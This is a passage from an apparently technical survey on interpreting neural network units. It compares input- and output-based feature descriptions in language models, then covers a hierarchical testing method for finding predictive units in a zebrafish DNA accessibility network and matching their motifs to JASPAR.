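A language model wrote a description from each set of evidence, and the researchers tested each description in two ways. In the input test, another model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the researchers checked whether the first five activated it more on average. In the output test, they amplified the feature while the model containing it wrote text, did the same with two random features, and asked a judge which of the three sets of texts matched the description, so guessing would be right a third of the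 time.

MaxAct generally did best on the input test, but the other two methods outperformed it on the output test, often by large margins. Combining all three usually gave the best results on both. In a manual comparison of 100 features, MaxAct and VocabProj gave similar descriptions for only 41.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, found a similar mismatch in another set of features. Among features with reliable descriptions of both input and output, the two differed in meaning for 70.7%. For example, a feature might respond to cats but make words such as "cute" and "lovely" more likely.

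This is the closest available parallel to ActMax and RelMax, and it suggests that neither is better for every purpose. Predicting when a unit will respond requires its activations, while changing the network's behaviour requires knowing the unit's effects. The parallel is inexact because RelMax shows inputs, whereas VocabProj and TokenChange show outputs.

*Circuit Insights* comes closer to how CRP and RelMax present their examples. Its CircuitLens method masks every input token that did not help activate a feature, then highlights the output tokens that the feature influenced. But it samples the texts by activation, so it doesn't test whether choosing them by relevance would be better.

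Output-based descriptions can also help with features that no text in a dataset activates, for which ActMax and RelMax have no examples. Gur-Arieh and colleagues sampled such "dead" features from Gemma-2, another language model, and wrote prompts based on the words each feature affects. The prompts activated 62% of the sampled features in the main signal that runs through the model, but only 9% of those in the neuron layers' outputs. Many of the features had therefore seemed dead only because the dataset lacked text that activates them.

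### Finding predictive units in a DNA model

DNA is a sequence built from four chemical letters, A, C, G and T. Proteins called transcription factors bind to short patterns in it, known as motifs, and help control which genes are active. *Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* (2026) studies a network that reads 512 letters of zebrafish DNA and predicts how accessible that stretch is to such proteins in each of 12 cell types.

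The network is convolutional, so CRP works much as it does for images. But a person can't tell at a glance from a row of letters that a unit responds to a certain motif. Each unit needs further analysis, so it helps to know which units are worth the effort. A ranking by relevance always puts some units at the top, even if they got there by chance.

The researchers therefore tested whether a unit's relevance helps predict differences in measured accessibility between cell types after accounting for the other units in its layer. They used the other units to predict both the unit's relevance and the measurements, then checked whether the errors in the two predictions were correlated.

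Two nearly identical units would both fail this test, since neither adds much to the other. To avoid missing them, the researchers grouped units with similar relevance into a tree. They tested the whole layer first and moved on to smaller groups only if the larger one passed. A group C in a layer of M units passes if:

p × M / |C| ≤ α

Here p is the p-value, |C| is the number of units in the group, and α is the upper limit on the chance of making even one false discovery in the layer. With 32 units and α = 0.05, the p-value must be at most 0.05 for the whole layer, 0.0125 for a group of eight, and about 0.0016 for a single unit.

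In a simulation, the network used 16 units, but only eight responded to motifs that affected the measurements. The eight units with the highest relevance included about half of the right ones, because relevance alone can't separate the two groups. The new test kept the chance of a false discovery close to 5% and found nearly all the right units once there were 2,000 or more sequences.

This makes the test less suitable for finding spurious features. An auditor would also want to see the other eight units, which the network uses without good reason. A watermark unit could also pass the test, because a watermark that appears mostly on one class helps predict the label in that dataset. A unit that passes is predictive in the data, but its pattern may not cause the outcome.

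In the zebrafish network, the test selected 112 of 352 units. The researchers used CRP heatmaps to extract a pattern for each unit and compared the patterns with JASPAR, a database of known motifs. First-layer units matched GATA2 for endoderm, TFAP2E for neural crest and TP73 for epidermal cells, all factors with known roles in those cell types. The network received no information about motifs during training, so the matches are independent evidence that CRP found real biological patterns. The error guarantee covers only the choice of units, not the patterns or their matches.

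### Reference examples and embeddings for unreadable inputs

For DNA, a useful reference example is a summary of many sequences. Suppose a unit's heatmaps highlight AGATAA, TGATAA and AGATAG in three places, with relevances of 2, 1 and 1. Weighting the letters by relevance gives this pattern:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common letter | A | G | A | T | A | A |
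| Share | 75% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |

The shared core, GATA, stands out even though each sequence contains hundreds of irrelevant letters. The heatmaps are essential because the motif can appear anywhere in a sequence, so comparing sequences letter by letter would fail, just as comparing shifted stripes pixel by pixel did.

JASPAR then links a pattern to a name, as CLIP does for images. These names have a firmer basis than CLIP's because they come from research on which proteins bind to which sequences, not from internet captions. But this works only for motifs in the database, just as CLIP-Dissect can choose only words on its list.

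Database matches could be turned into an embedding by giving each unit a vector of its similarities to known motifs, so that units responding to related motifs would lie close together. The vector could instead hold the unit's average relevance for each of the 12 cell types. This would group units by what the network uses them for, even when their patterns match nothing in JASPAR. Biologists could check either version by testing whether neighbouring units respond to motifs with related functions. To find out what an unmatched pattern does, they would have to change it in real DNA and measure the effect.
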